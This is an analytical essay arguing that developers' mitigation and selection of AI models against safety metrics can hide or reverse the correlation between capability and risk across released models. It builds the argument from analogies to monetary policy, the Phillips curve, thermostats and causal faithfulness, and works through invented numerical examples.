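# Whether tuning AI models to safety metrics makes those metrics' correlations uninformative about risk

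## The question, the argument and the terms

Before an AI company releases a large model, it usually scores the model on safety tests, such as how often it answers dangerous requests, and changes the model if the scores are bad. After the release, outside researchers correlate the same scores, or scores from similar tests, with the models' capabilities, hoping to learn whether more capable models carry more risk. By then, the companies have already acted on the scores. Economists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because central banks act on the statistics that economists later study.

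Suppose an observer plots capability scores against failure rates on a safety test for twenty released models from several companies, and finds no correlation. This does not necessarily mean that capability is unrelated to risk, or that next year's more capable models will be no more dangerous than this year's.

Real plots of this kind exist. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested 21 models from 2024–25 on forbidden requests wrapped in "jailbreak" text meant to get past a model's refusals. The rank correlation between safety on this test and a capability score built from two question-answering benchmarks was +0.08, on a scale where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they agree exactly. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of how inclined models are to act unsafely, likewise found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular capability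 rating, and it describes capability as "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. Wang and colleagues are more guarded, writing that "none of this is causal" about the differences they found between and within companies.

The usual method for such a comparison comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of a few dozen models on a dozen capability benchmarks, standardised the scores on each benchmark, and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's position along this component is its capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark oriented so that higher meant safer. They took a high correlation as a sign that the benchmark mostly measures capability, a low one as a sign that it measures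 something distinct, and a negative one as a sign that safety gets worse as capability rises. Their main worry was that companies could pass off ordinary capability gains as safety progress, and the method is sensible for that purpose. Their interpretation of negative correlations goes further, since it can easily be read as a claim about how capability affects safety.

### Where the points come from

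The observer's twenty points are only the models that developers released, with their final scores after any changes. A developer trains several candidate models, or several versions of one, and measures them. If a safety score is poor, the developer responds with measures such as more safety training, input and output filters, or limits on who gets access. It then measures again, perhaps over several rounds, before releasing the model or holding it back.

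According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the major developers assess new models before deployment to decide when extra safeguards are needed, and in 2025 several of them released models with added filters against queries about weapons development. Their published frameworks tie safeguards to capability in particular. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3, which it applied because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the relevant capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists other decisions that follow from test results, including restricting access, delaying deployment and investigating further.

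A careful developer should do all of this. Doing so also makes a model's safeguards depend partly on its capability and partly on its scores, the two quantities the observer plots against each other.

### Terms and a simple equation

Capability, written c, is how well a model performs tasks, usually summarised from several benchmarks. Risk, r, is the expected harm from a model in use, combining its likelihood and severity. Nobody observes r directly, so people use a safety metric, s, which is a score meant to track risk, such as the failure rate on a set of test requests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats benchmarks as "indirect evidence" for the quantities in a risk model, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that evaluation results cannot express risk on their own.

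Mitigation, m, is anything a developer does to lower a model's risk. The other causes of risk, u, are everything that affects risk apart from capability and mitigation, such as who uses the model, which tools they connect it to, and what happened to be in its training data. Tuning means changing a model, or the process that makes it, in response to a metric. Model selection means choosing which candidates to keep or release based on their scores.

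A simple equation ties these together:

r = κc − θm + u

Kappa (κ) is the structural effect of capability, or how much risk would change if capability rose by one unit while mitigation and everything else stayed the same. Economists use the same letter for the slope of the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and slack in the economy. Theta (θ) is the strength of mitigation, or how much risk one unit of mitigation removes.

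The equation is a simplification. Real safeguards do not just add up, and κ need not be a single number or positive. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands, so κ may be negative for accidents and positive for misuse. The equation is also not an established result about AI. In what seems to be the closest published work, *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (2026), Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues warn that developers' logged data are "policy-induced", meaning that an earlier rule, not chance, decided what was done in each case. Their example is a system that sends harder queries to a larger model, which makes the larger model look worse in a naive comparison. But they address choices made during development, not comparisons of safety scores across released models. Applying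 the economists' argument to those scores is therefore an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose two models have capabilities of 40 and 80, κ is 0.5, θ is 1, and the other causes of risk are zero. Without mitigation, their risks would be 20 and 40. The developer considers a risk of 10 acceptable, so it applies 10 units of mitigation to the weaker model and 30 to the stronger one, which brings both to 10. If the safety metric tracks risk perfectly, the observer sees the same score for both models, even though each point of capability adds half a unit of risk.

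### Three things a reader might want to learn

People bring different questions to the observer's plot, and the answer to one can be useless for another.

Someone deciding whether to train a much more capable model wants to know the structural effect, κ (0.5 in the example), because it determines how much extra mitigation the new model will need to stay at the same level of risk.

A customer choosing among today's models, or a regulator checking them, wants to know the present level of risk. For that purpose, the height of the points matters far more than the slope. If all twenty failure rates are low and the test is a good one, the flat plot is good news for the customer, whether the risk is low by nature or because somebody worked to lower it.

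It matters a great deal to anyone asking what the risk would be if mitigation or conditions changed. Without safeguards, the risks of the two models in the example rise from 10 each to 20 and 40. Something similar happens to models whose weights are public. *Code Red!* (2025) tested 70 models on harmful programming requests and found that fine-tuned versions of existing models were usually more harmful than the originals. The developers of some of these versions had deliberately trained them on data without refusals. This lowered m in the equation and restored whatever risk m had been reducing.

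*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes evaluating existing models, which testers can interact with directly, from forecasting future models, whose capabilities testers have to infer. A low score today is relevant to evaluating an existing model. To forecast a future one, an observer would need to know both κ and how much mitigation its developer will apply.

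### Correlation and structural effect

How far can the slope on a plot stray from κ? Suppose for now that the metric tracks risk perfectly. Then the line that best fits the points has the slope

κ − θb + d

where b is the amount by which mitigation rises, on average across the plotted models, for each extra unit of capability, and d is the same thing for the other causes of risk. In the example mitigation goes up by 20 units when capability goes up by 40, so b is 0.5, d is zero, and the slope is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient always has the same sign as this slope, and is zero when the slope is zero. A correlation therefore matches the structural effect only if mitigation and the other causes of risk do not move with capability, or if their movements happen to cancel.

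*Code Red!* reports that, among the models whose size is public, larger ones gave fewer harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.27. It suggests that the reason could be better filtering or a more sophisticated understanding of which queries are harmful. Better filtering would be more mitigation on larger models (a positive b), while better understanding would be an effect of capability itself (a negative κ for this kind of harm). The correlation fits either explanation, yet *Code Red!* concludes that scaling up a model makes it better at giving safe answers, which only the second would support.

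Testing more models would reduce sampling error, but it would not separate filtering from understanding, because every new model also has filters. If we treat the 21 models tested by Wang and colleagues as independent draws, a correlation of +0.08 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to +0.5. When the researchers enlarged the jailbreak comparison to 41 models, the estimate moved to +0.34.

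Economists and statisticians call this second problem one of identification. Identification is the question of whether the available data could reveal a quantity even with unlimited observations. *A general theory of identification* (2020) distinguishes it from statistical inference, which teaches "how" to learn from data, while identification analysis explains "what" one can learn from it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans named the idea in 1949. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) describes his definition as follows: two structures are indistinguishable if they generate identical distributions of the data, and a quantity is identified only if it takes the same value in every admissible structure that fits.

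*WARNING* (2010), a paper on uncertainty in economics and finance, works through the textbook case of supply and demand. Each recorded price and quantity is a point where a supply curve crosses a demand curve. Because both curves shift, the recorded points are scattered, and even infinitely many of them would not determine either curve.

The two invented models have the same problem. The observer sees capabilities of 40 and 80 and a risk of 10 for each. One explanation is the one already given, with κ at 0.5 and heavy mitigation on the stronger model. Another is that capability has no effect, nobody mitigated anything, and other causes put both models at 10. Both explanations produce the same plot, and would do so even for a thousand models made under the same rule. Their predictions differ only if the safeguards are removed, when the risks would be 20 and 40 under the first explanation but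 still 10 for both models under the second. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), only better data, not more data, can resolve problems of this kind. Better data might include scores from before mitigation or a record of how much mitigation each model received.

### The argument in premises

The argument about AI safety metrics is adapted from one in economics about inflation. In *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, McLeay and Tenreyro (2019) showed that a central bank doing its job well will push inflation and output in opposite directions, which obscures the upward slope of the Phillips curve.

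1. Developers tune models to the metrics that observers later correlate with capability, or select models by them.
2. They do so strongly enough to offset or filter out much of capability's effect on risk.
3. The variation left over is not independent of other causes of risk.

Therefore the correlation does not reveal the structural effect.

The first premise is about what developers do and which numbers they look at. It would be false if outsiders used tests that developers had never seen and that had little in common with the developers' own tests.

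The second is about the strength of two mechanisms, control and selection. Under control, mitigation offsets capability's effect, as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature whatever the weather. Under selection, candidates with bad scores are never released, so the observer's plot lacks the points that might have given it a slope. Either mechanism can be weak. If mitigation offset only a tenth of capability's effect and nothing else interfered, the observed slope would be nine tenths of κ, a difference that would concern few people.

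The third premise is that there are no models, or none that anyone can identify, among which both mitigation and the other causes of risk are unrelated to capability. An observer who could identify such models could use them to estimate κ. They might exist if, for example, a company had shipped a few models on dates fixed by contract, before its safety team could react to their scores, and the contracts had nothing to do with how risky the models were. Other models that escape heavy tuning may not meet these conditions. They may come from small companies with different training data and different users, for example, and then u varies along with c.

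If all three premises hold, a real effect of capability may be missing from the plot or appear with the wrong sign. This report calls both outcomes "masking". The premises don't show that there is an effect to mask. The plot would also be flat if κ were zero, and the argument gives no reason to think κ is large rather than small.

The three premises also give no reason to doubt the scores themselves. In the example, both models really are at 10. A further premise does give a reason to doubt the scores.

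4. Tuning weakens the metric's link to risk.

This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. For example, a developer might train a model on requests that resemble those in a well-known test. The model then fails the test less often but still answers dangerous requests phrased differently. In that case s falls further than r, and the scores may also misstate the present level of risk, which would be a problem even for the customer who cared only about the height of the points.

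## How successful control removes a correlation

A good thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel on cold days and less on mild ones, so the room stays at about 20 degrees all winter. In daily records, room temperature would be uncorrelated with fuel use and outdoor temperature, even though both affect it. Fuel use would rise almost exactly as the outdoor temperature fell, so someone reading the records might wrongly conclude that burning fuel makes the weather cold.

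A developer that adds mitigation as capability rises is in the thermostat's position.

### From monetary policy to a car on a hilly road

Economists call this argument "Milton Friedman's thermostat", although an early version was a criticism of Friedman. In 1963 Kareken and Solow objected that a perfectly successful monetary policy would leave no correlation between changes in money and the level of economic activity. A few years later a similar dispute arose over British budgets. Prest argued that economists could learn something about whether policy had steadied the economy from the correlation between public spending and the use of the economy's capacity. Worswick replied that they could learn little or nothing from it.

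Peston (1972), in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*, took Worswick's side and worked the point out in a small model. Slightly simplified, it is

Z_t = ρZ_{t−1} + U_{t−1} + e_t

Z is the target, such as the gap between national output and its average. U is the policy lever, which Peston calls an instrument, such as government spending. Rho (ρ) is the fraction of a gap that carries over into the next period, and e is an unforeseeable shock. The best policy, U_t = −ρZ_t, cancels the carry-over and leaves only the shock. Spending is then uncorrelated with output in the next period, even though it affects that output.

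A less skilful government produces a correlation, but a confusing one. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the shocks have a variance of 1. Without any policy, output has a variance of 2.78. If the government cuts spending by 0.5 for each unit of excess output, the variance falls to 1.10, and the correlation between spending and the next period's output is −0.3. If it overreacts and cuts spending by 1.1 per unit, the variance is again 1.10, but the correlation is +0.3. If it cuts spending by 1.7 per unit, the variance is 5.26, higher than with no policy, and the correlation is +0.9.

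Peston's conclusion that the correlation "throws no light on the effectiveness of policy" is slightly too strong, because his formula leaves out the sign of the government's response. With the sign restored, a negative correlation in this model occurs only with a stabilising policy. A positive correlation can occur with a stabilising or a destabilising policy, and the best policy produces a correlation of zero.

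The economist Nick Rowe later used a car as the example instead of the economy, in a blog post that Henry Farrell quoted at length in the Washington Monthly. A passenger who knows nothing about cars sees the pedal and the road go up and down while a skilled driver keeps the speed constant. The passenger could easily decide that neither the pedal nor the hills affect the speed. Farrell, a political scientist, thought election campaigns might similarly matter a good deal without appearing to, because their staff respond to changing conditions.

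### Deriving the zero

Take the earlier equation, r = κc − θm + u, and suppose the developer tolerates a risk of r*. Before release it makes a forecast of u, written û, and then applies just enough mitigation to bring the expected risk to r*:

m = (κc + û − r*)/θ

Putting this into the first equation gives

r = κc − (κc + û − r*) + u = r* + (u − û)

Capability has dropped out, leaving the tolerated risk plus the developer's forecast error. If the forecast makes the best use of what the developer knows, its errors are unrelated to capability, because otherwise the developer could use capability to improve the forecast. The correlation between r and c is therefore zero, whatever the value of κ. The two invented models with capabilities of 40 and 80 followed this rule, with r* at 10 and û at zero.

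### Why measuring mitigation may not help

Comparing models that received the same amount of mitigation, which is roughly what adding m to a regression does, may not solve the problem. Suppose two models each received 20 units. One has a capability of 60, and its developer foresees no other source of risk. The other has a capability of 40, but its developer expects customers to connect it to dangerous tools and forecasts 10 extra units of risk. With κ at 0.5, θ at 1 and r* at 10, the rule prescribes 20 units for both. If the forecasts are right, both models have a risk of 10.

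Among models with equal mitigation m, a more capable one must have a lower û, by exactly enough to offset κ. The regression therefore gives capability a coefficient of zero instead of 0.5. It also gives mitigation zero instead of −1, so an observer who took that coefficient literally would conclude that the safeguards do nothing.

If û is the same for all models, the regression also fails, because mitigation is then an exact function of capability and no calculation can separate their effects. Rowe makes this point about the pedal and the hills. He adds that watching an unskilled driver doesn't help either, because the variation in speed then reflects only the driver's forecast errors.

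*Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a short class exercise, seems to contradict him. In it, a householder sets the heating each morning according to the outdoor temperature, but makes small errors in measuring and adjusting. If these errors are unrelated to everything else that affects the house, a regression of indoor temperature on outdoor temperature and heating correctly estimates the effect of each.

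The disagreement comes down to why mitigation differs between equally capable models. The regression can estimate κ and θ from differences that arise by accident, such as when an engineer misreads a setting and applies less mitigation, but not from differences that arise because a developer rightly expected less danger. When both reasons apply, the regression recovers only part of each effect. For example, if forecasts account for three quarters of the variance in mitigation among equally capable models and accidents account for the rest, the estimates are a quarter of the true values, or 0.125 for capability and −0.25 for mitigation. To work out these proportions, an observer would need to know why each developer chose the amount of mitigation it did, which even a complete record of every safeguard would not show.

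### When control is only partial

No developer hits its target exactly. Let a be the share of capability's effect that mitigation offsets. If the other causes of risk are unrelated to capability, the slope on the observer's plot is

(1 − a)κ

With κ at 0.5, a developer that offsets half the effect leaves a slope of 0.25. One that offsets nine tenths leaves 0.05.

An observer would struggle to distinguish a slope of 0.05 from zero. Suppose capability has a standard deviation of 15 across models, and the other causes of risk have a standard deviation of 5. Without mitigation, the correlation between capability and risk would be 0.83, which is easy to detect even with twenty models. If mitigation offsets nine tenths of capability's effect on risk, the correlation drops to 0.15. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 350 models.

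Partial control also makes mitigation look harmful. When a is 0.9, the more capable models have both more mitigation and slightly more risk. Across models, risk therefore rises by about 0.11 for each extra unit of mitigation, even though each unit lowers risk by 1. Rowe's driver can give the same impression. If he underestimates the hills, he presses the pedal too little on the way up, and the passenger sees the car slow down whenever the pedal goes down.

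If a is above 1, the slope becomes negative. At a = 1.2 the slope is −0.1, and the most capable models are the safest, even though capability by itself makes models more dangerous. This could happen because a developer overestimates κ, underestimates how well its safeguards work, or wants a wider safety margin for its strongest models.

Control can also fail when the controller reaches its limit. Rowe describes a hill so steep that the car slows down even with the pedal to the floor. If the developer in the example had only 30 units of mitigation, risk would stay at 10 up to a capability of 80 and then rise by half a unit for each further point, reaching 20 at a capability of 100. An observer whose models were all below 80 would see no sign of this rise in the plot.

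### Faithfulness

Statisticians and philosophers have met the same problem while developing methods for inferring causes from data. These methods represent a causal hypothesis as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and look for diagrams that fit the observed correlations. To rule out more diagrams, many methods assume faithfulness, roughly the assumption that causally connected variables are correlated unless the diagram implies otherwise. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) summarizes this as "no causation without correlation". A method that relied on this assumption would remove the arrow from capability to risk if the plot were flat.

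Kennaway argues that control systems routinely violate faithfulness, and he simulated several to demonstrate this. In the simplest, a controller tries to hold a variable P at a target value. Its output, O, changes at a rate proportional to the difference between P and the target. P is the sum of O and an outside disturbance, D. For a thermostat, P is the room temperature, O the heating and D the weather. Kennaway ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds, with D varying randomly on a timescale of about a second and the controller settling in about a hundredth of a second.

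| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No, only by way of the controlled variable | −0.999 |

In these runs, Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. The two pairs of variables with a direct causal link therefore show no detectable correlation, while the pair without one is almost perfectly correlated.

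He then assumed that the experimenter could measure all of the disturbance except a part that made up a tenth of its variance. With everything measured, output plus disturbance equals P, so the correlation between that sum and P is exactly 1. Leaving out the unmeasured part cut the correlation to 0.13 because that part, though small compared with the whole disturbance, was about seven times as large as the variation that the controller had left in P. An observer of AI models who had measured capability, mitigation and most of the other causes of risk could fail for the same reason.

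Unlike the developer in the derivation, Kennaway's controller never senses D and contains no model of how D affects P. It only measures P and keeps adjusting its output. A developer can do this too, without knowing κ. Suppose it tests a model, finds the risk above 10, adds half a unit of mitigation for each unit of excess, and tests again. With θ at 1, every round halves the excess. The stronger of the two invented models starts at a risk of 40 and the weaker at 20. After five rounds they are at about 10.9 and 10.3, and the slope between them has fallen from 0.5 to less than 0.02, which means the developer has offset 97% of capability's effect on risk.

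### Whether the argument begs the question

Jason Smith, a physicist who blogs about economics, thinks the thermostat argument proves nothing. In *Milton Friedman's Thermostat, redux* (2019), he imagines telling Friedman's ghost that monetary policy and inflation seem uncorrelated, so the simplest explanation is that one does not affect the other. The ghost replies with the story of the car. Smith answers that we believe the gas pedal works only because we already have other evidence that it does. He concludes that when we have such evidence, we can cite it directly instead of the thermostat, and otherwise the argument assumes what it was supposed to prove.

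A reader commented on the post that if people identify a risk and manage it successfully, the system behaves just as it would if the risk had never existed. One of his examples is the year-2000 computer problem, which sceptics could later dismiss because so little went wrong. He thinks the simplest explanation, that there was never any danger, is mistaken.

Smith is right that a flat plot and an analogy to thermostats cannot show that κ is positive. Someone who answered every null result this way could never be proved wrong. But the argument can still give an observer reason not to conclude that κ is zero, if there is evidence of a controller. That evidence can be independent of κ. For example, anyone can see that a furnace burns more fuel on cold days, and developers publish frameworks that tie safeguards to capability.

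A flat plot can be evidence that capability affects risk if we also have evidence about the controller. Suppose mitigation rises by half a unit for each point of capability, and experiments on individual models, with and without their safeguards, show that each unit of mitigation removes one unit of risk. If capability had no effect, risk would fall by half a unit per point, and the plot would slope downward. A flat plot therefore implies that κ is 0.5, provided the other causes of risk do not change with capability. This calculation does not require the system to fail, contrary to the claim by the reader commenting on Smith's post that only a failure can prove a managed risk is real.

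Kennaway describes a more general check, the Test for the Controlled Variable. The experimenter disturbs the system in a way that should affect some variable. If the variable barely moves and something else changes to oppose the disturbance, a control system is probably at work. The test works only if the controller is able to counteract the disturbance.

### Whether exact cancellation is too unlikely to matter

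Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, who helped develop the diagram methods, have defended faithfulness by arguing that exact cancellation is vastly improbable. If the other causes of risk do not vary with capability, the slope on the observer's plot is κ − θb, where b is the extra mitigation per unit of capability. The slope is zero only if θb equals κ exactly, which has probability zero when the values are drawn at random from a continuous range. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* similarly notes that the cancellation is no longer exact if the householder's heating offsets 0.999 of the outdoor temperature instead of all of it.

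This matters in principle, but it would be little help to someone with twenty models. Offsetting 99.9% of an effect of 0.5 leaves a slope of 0.0005, which is too small to detect. Even offsetting 90% was enough to hide the effect in the earlier example.

The defence also assumes that the numbers are, in effect, drawn at random. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, recounts a counterexample by the philosopher Daniel Steel. A city improves its roads, and its planners worry that drivers will speed and have more fatal accidents. They hire just enough extra police to offset the danger, because their budget is limited. If they succeed, the better roads have no net effect on deaths, because the planners aimed for that result. A developer that wants to meet a risk target while keeping its model as useful as possible has a similar reason to stop at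 the target.

Weinberger thinks that homeostasis, in which a system holds a quantity steady despite outside disturbances, needs a different explanation. His main example is the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. A brief change in the engine's workload affects its speed for a moment, and each moment's speed affects the next, but a hundred steps later the speed no longer depends on the original disturbance. Because the influence dies away along a single chain of causes, no two opposing paths have to match exactly, and the probability argument does not apply. Kennaway likewise found that his zero correlations persisted when the controller's settings changed.

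The governor is only a partial model for AI developers. Weinberger notes that it corrects for temporary changes in workload, but a lasting change alters the engine's speed. Increases in a model's capability are lasting, so whether their effect disappears depends on how the developer responds. A developer who keeps adding mitigation until the score reaches its target will remove nearly all of the effect, as in the five rounds above, but one who sets mitigation in proportion to the remaining excess will always leave some of it. For example, if θ is 1 and the developer applies nine units of mitigation per unit of remaining excess, the slope settles at 0.05, the same as when the developer offsets nine tenths of the effect.

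Weinberger thinks causal inference is still possible under homeostasis if researchers keep track of the time scale. Turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat warms the air for a while, but he argues that it is not a cause of the room's long-run temperature. By the same reasoning, a flat plot of released models can correctly describe what happens when capability rises and developers keep responding as they do now. The structural effect belongs to a shorter time scale, after a model has become more capable and before anyone has responded. An observer can see it only in measurements taken during that period or if the response stops.

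## How trading capability against risk reverses the sign

So far, only the limits of the developer's safeguards could stop it from holding risk at the tolerated level. But lowering risk often has drawbacks, such as making the product less capable. A developer that weighs risk against capability will accept some extra risk to avoid losing too much capability. More capable models can then look safer, even though capability itself makes models more dangerous. Economists have worked this out in detail for central banks, which face a similar trade-off between inflation and output.

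### The Phillips curve and the central bank

The Phillips curve is the tendency of inflation to rise when an economy produces more than it can sustain and firms have to compete for scarce workers and materials. It is named after A. W. Phillips, who in 1958 plotted British wage inflation against unemployment over nearly a century and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. The pattern did not last. *UK Phillips Curves and Monetary Policy* (Haldane and Quah, 1999) plots price inflation against unemployment for each month since 1948, and the points form a nearly vertical cluster up to 1979 and a nearly horizontal one after that. In the United States, too, inflation has seemed unrelated to the state of the economy in recent decades, and some economists concluded that the curve had flattened or disappeared.

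McLeay and Tenreyro argue that this is what a working Phillips curve looks like when a central bank does its job. In their model the curve is

π_t = βE_tπ_{t+1} + κx_t + u_t

Here π is inflation measured from the bank's target, and x is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. βE_tπ_{t+1} is the inflation people expect next period, multiplied by β, a number just below 1. u is a cost-push shock, such as a jump in oil prices, which raises inflation whatever the output gap. The slope κ is positive by assumption.

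The bank influences demand through interest rates, and the model simplifies this by letting it choose x directly. In each period it takes people's expectations as given and minimises

π² + λx²

where lambda (λ) is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. Because of the squares, overshooting is as bad as undershooting, and one large miss is worse than several small ones.

If the bank raises x slightly, inflation rises by κ times as much. The first term of the loss therefore changes at the rate 2κπ and the second at the rate 2λx. At the minimum these must add up to zero, which gives

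π = −(λ/κ)x

McLeay and Tenreyro call this the targeting rule. It has a negative slope because the bank accepts both higher inflation and lower output after a cost shock. When oil prices jump, for example, the bank could bring inflation all the way back to target only by causing a deep recession, so it settles for a milder recession and some extra inflation. With the numbers McLeay and Tenreyro use, a cost shock of one percentage point leaves inflation about 0.8 points above target and output 4.7% below its sustainable level.

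Demand shocks would reveal the Phillips curve if the bank left them alone. A burst of consumer spending, for example, pushes output and inflation up together, along the curve. The bank's two goals therefore don't conflict, so it cancels the shock completely. Only cost shocks are left, and these shift the whole curve up or down. Each observed point is where the shifted curve crosses the bank's rule, and because the rule doesn't move, all the points lie on it. Haldane and Quah had derived the same result twenty years earlier.

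### Simultaneity bias

Economists call the resulting error simultaneity bias. It arises when the supposed cause is partly a response to something else that affects the outcome. Leaving expectations aside, the line that best fits the points has the slope

κ + Cov(x, u)/Var(x)

The second term is the bias, which is negative here because the bank lowers output when costs rise. When output varies only because the bank responds to costs, the bias is larger in magnitude than κ.

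In a comment on the paper, Rognlie (2020) compares the Phillips curve to a demand curve. A plot of quantity against price shows the demand curve only if shifts in supply caused the variation. He thinks economists understand this about demand but forget it when they deny the Phillips curve because of a weak correlation.

McLeay and Tenreyro simulated 1,000 periods with a true Phillips curve slope κ of 0.1275 and a λ of 0.0213. A regression of inflation on the output gap gave a slope of about −0.167, which is −λ/κ. Because κ is in the denominator, a steeper Phillips curve produces a flatter line in the data. Vansteenberghe writes that identification gets worse as policy gets better.

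Real central banks make forecasting errors, have to estimate how much the economy can sustainably produce, and do not know exactly how strongly interest rates will act. McLeay and Tenreyro add these errors to the targeting rule. An error shifts the rule but not the Phillips curve, so the observed point moves along the curve. The more the errors vary relative to the cost shocks, the more clearly the data show the curve.

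| Variance of cost shocks relative to policy errors | Estimated slope (true slope 0.1275) |
|---|---|
| 100 times as large | −0.167 |
| Equal | −0.087 |
| One hundredth | 0.252 |

In the last row the estimate is about twice the true slope. The errors in this simulation fade gradually, so when output is high people expect inflation to stay high, which raises inflation further. When McLeay and Tenreyro controlled for expected inflation, the estimate fell to 0.1275. Solving their equations for exactly these variances gives 0.24 without the control and 0.12 with it, so the estimate's match with the true slope to four decimal places is probably a little lucky. The middle row is more informative, because the slope still has the wrong sign even when the bank's errors vary as much as the shocks it responds to.

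The bank in these simulations cannot commit to future policy. McLeay and Tenreyro also consider a bank that can. It promises to keep output low for a while after a cost shock has passed, because the promise itself restrains inflation. The points are more scattered in this case, but the estimated slope is still negative, at −0.085.

In their slides, *Optimal Inflation and the Phillips Curve*, McLeay and Tenreyro call the missing correlation a "challenge for econometricians, not for the model". As with the thermostat, this defence needs independent evidence of the effect, and they look for it in data from US cities.

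### A developer that gives up capability

The same model can describe an AI developer. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers. Let x be the capability of a released model relative to the developer's plan, and let r now be its risk relative to the level the developer tolerates. The developer expects a model released exactly as planned to be exactly tolerable. Testing then turns up other causes of risk, u, which may be better or worse than expected:

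r = κx + u

Mitigation is the same for every model, so the developer can lower risk only by giving up capability. It might release a smaller version, withhold some tools, or limit how long the model can work on its own. The developer minimises r² + λx², with κ at 0.5 and λ at 0.25.

The targeting rule is r = −(λ/κ)x, or r = −0.5x. Combining it with the equation for risk gives x = −u and r = 0.5u. Suppose, as before, that the planned capability is 60 and the tolerated risk is 10. Three models might turn out as follows.

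| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected risk found in testing (u) | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Risk if released as planned | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Capability as released | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Risk as released | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Model A turned out to be dangerous, so the developer limited its capability to 50. Reducing its risk to 10 would have meant cutting capability to 40, which is as bad as changing nothing, given how the developer weighs capability against risk. Model C turned out safer than expected, so the developer released a more capable version.

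An observer sees only the last two rows, where risk falls by half a unit for each extra point of capability and the correlation is −1. But each extra point actually causes risk to rise by half a unit. If the developer trusted the plot and released Model A at a capability of 70 to make it safer, its risk would be 25.

Haldane and Quah similarly warn central banks against taking a flat Phillips curve as evidence that they can raise output with little extra inflation. In their model, the data look flattest when no such trade-off exists and the bank has acted on that knowledge.

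The weight λ determines whether the plot is flat or falling. A developer that cares only about risk has a λ of zero. It gives up two points of capability for each unit of unexpected risk, so every model ends up at 10 and the plot is flat, as it was with the thermostat. If λ is 1 instead of 0.25, the developer gives up only 0.4 points per unit, and the slope is −2. If nothing else varies, the more weight a developer puts on protecting capability, the more capability appears to improve safety.

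In practice capability also varies for reasons unrelated to risk. A training run may come out stronger than planned, or a contract may force an early launch. Call these departures v, and assume that they are independent of u. Then x = −u + v, and the slope becomes

0.5 − Var(u)/(Var(u) + Var(v))

| Variance of v relative to u | Observed slope (true effect 0.5) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | −0.4 | −0.8 |
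| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| Nine times | +0.4 | +0.8 |

The three rows differ only in how much accidental variation there is in the developer's releases. The developer's aims and the effect of capability on risk are the same in all three. The zero in the middle row arises differently from the thermostat's zero, because risk still varies from model to model but two tendencies of equal strength cancel out. An observer who knew which differences in capability came from v could recover κ from those differences alone.

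### If the developer does not know κ

No developer knows κ as exactly as the central bank in McLeay and Tenreyro's model knows the Phillips curve. Even people who model release decisions have to guess at such quantities. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of when to release a powerful AI system, uses a panel of language models to estimate AI capabilities from benchmark results and tries a range of values for developers' costs, because neither is directly observable.

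But the reversal does not require such knowledge. Suppose the developer follows a rule of thumb and keeps weakening a model until its capability is two points below plan for each unit of risk still above the tolerated level. This rule does not use κ or λ, but it gives the same result as before, x = −u and r = 0.5u.

Bergholt, Furlanetto and Vaccaro-Grange (2024), in *Did Monetary Policy Kill the Phillips Curve?*, find something similar for central banks. The bank in their model doesn't minimise anything. It follows a Taylor rule, a simple formula that raises interest rates when inflation or output goes up. If shocks do not persist, the observed slope is

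(κ − φaR)/(1 + φ²R)

where φ is how strongly the bank reacts to inflation, and R is the variance of supply shocks (anything that shifts the Phillips curve) divided by that of demand shocks. The positive number a depends on how spending reacts to interest rates and how the bank reacts to output. With their baseline values, κ is about 0.26 and the slope turns negative once R exceeds about 0.15. If the bank reacts twice as strongly to inflation, it turns negative at about half that value.

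A Taylor rule does not always reverse the sign, though. McLeay and Tenreyro ran a large Bank of England forecasting model, first with a Taylor rule estimated from data and then with the policy that minimises the bank's loss. The slope was positive under the Taylor rule and negative under the optimal policy. Both results fit the formula, in which the sign depends on how strongly the bank reacts and which shocks are common. By analogy, to show that the sign of a correlation is wrong, an observer would need evidence that developers respond to risk, and also some idea of how strongly they respond and how much capability varies for other reasons.

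A developer might also misjudge the unexpected risk, u. If its forecast is the best it can make with what it knows, it sets x equal to minus the forecast. The slope is still −0.5, because the forecast errors are unrelated to the developer's choice of x. But the errors scatter the points, which weakens the correlation. If the forecasts capture half the variance of u, the correlation goes from −1 to about −0.45.

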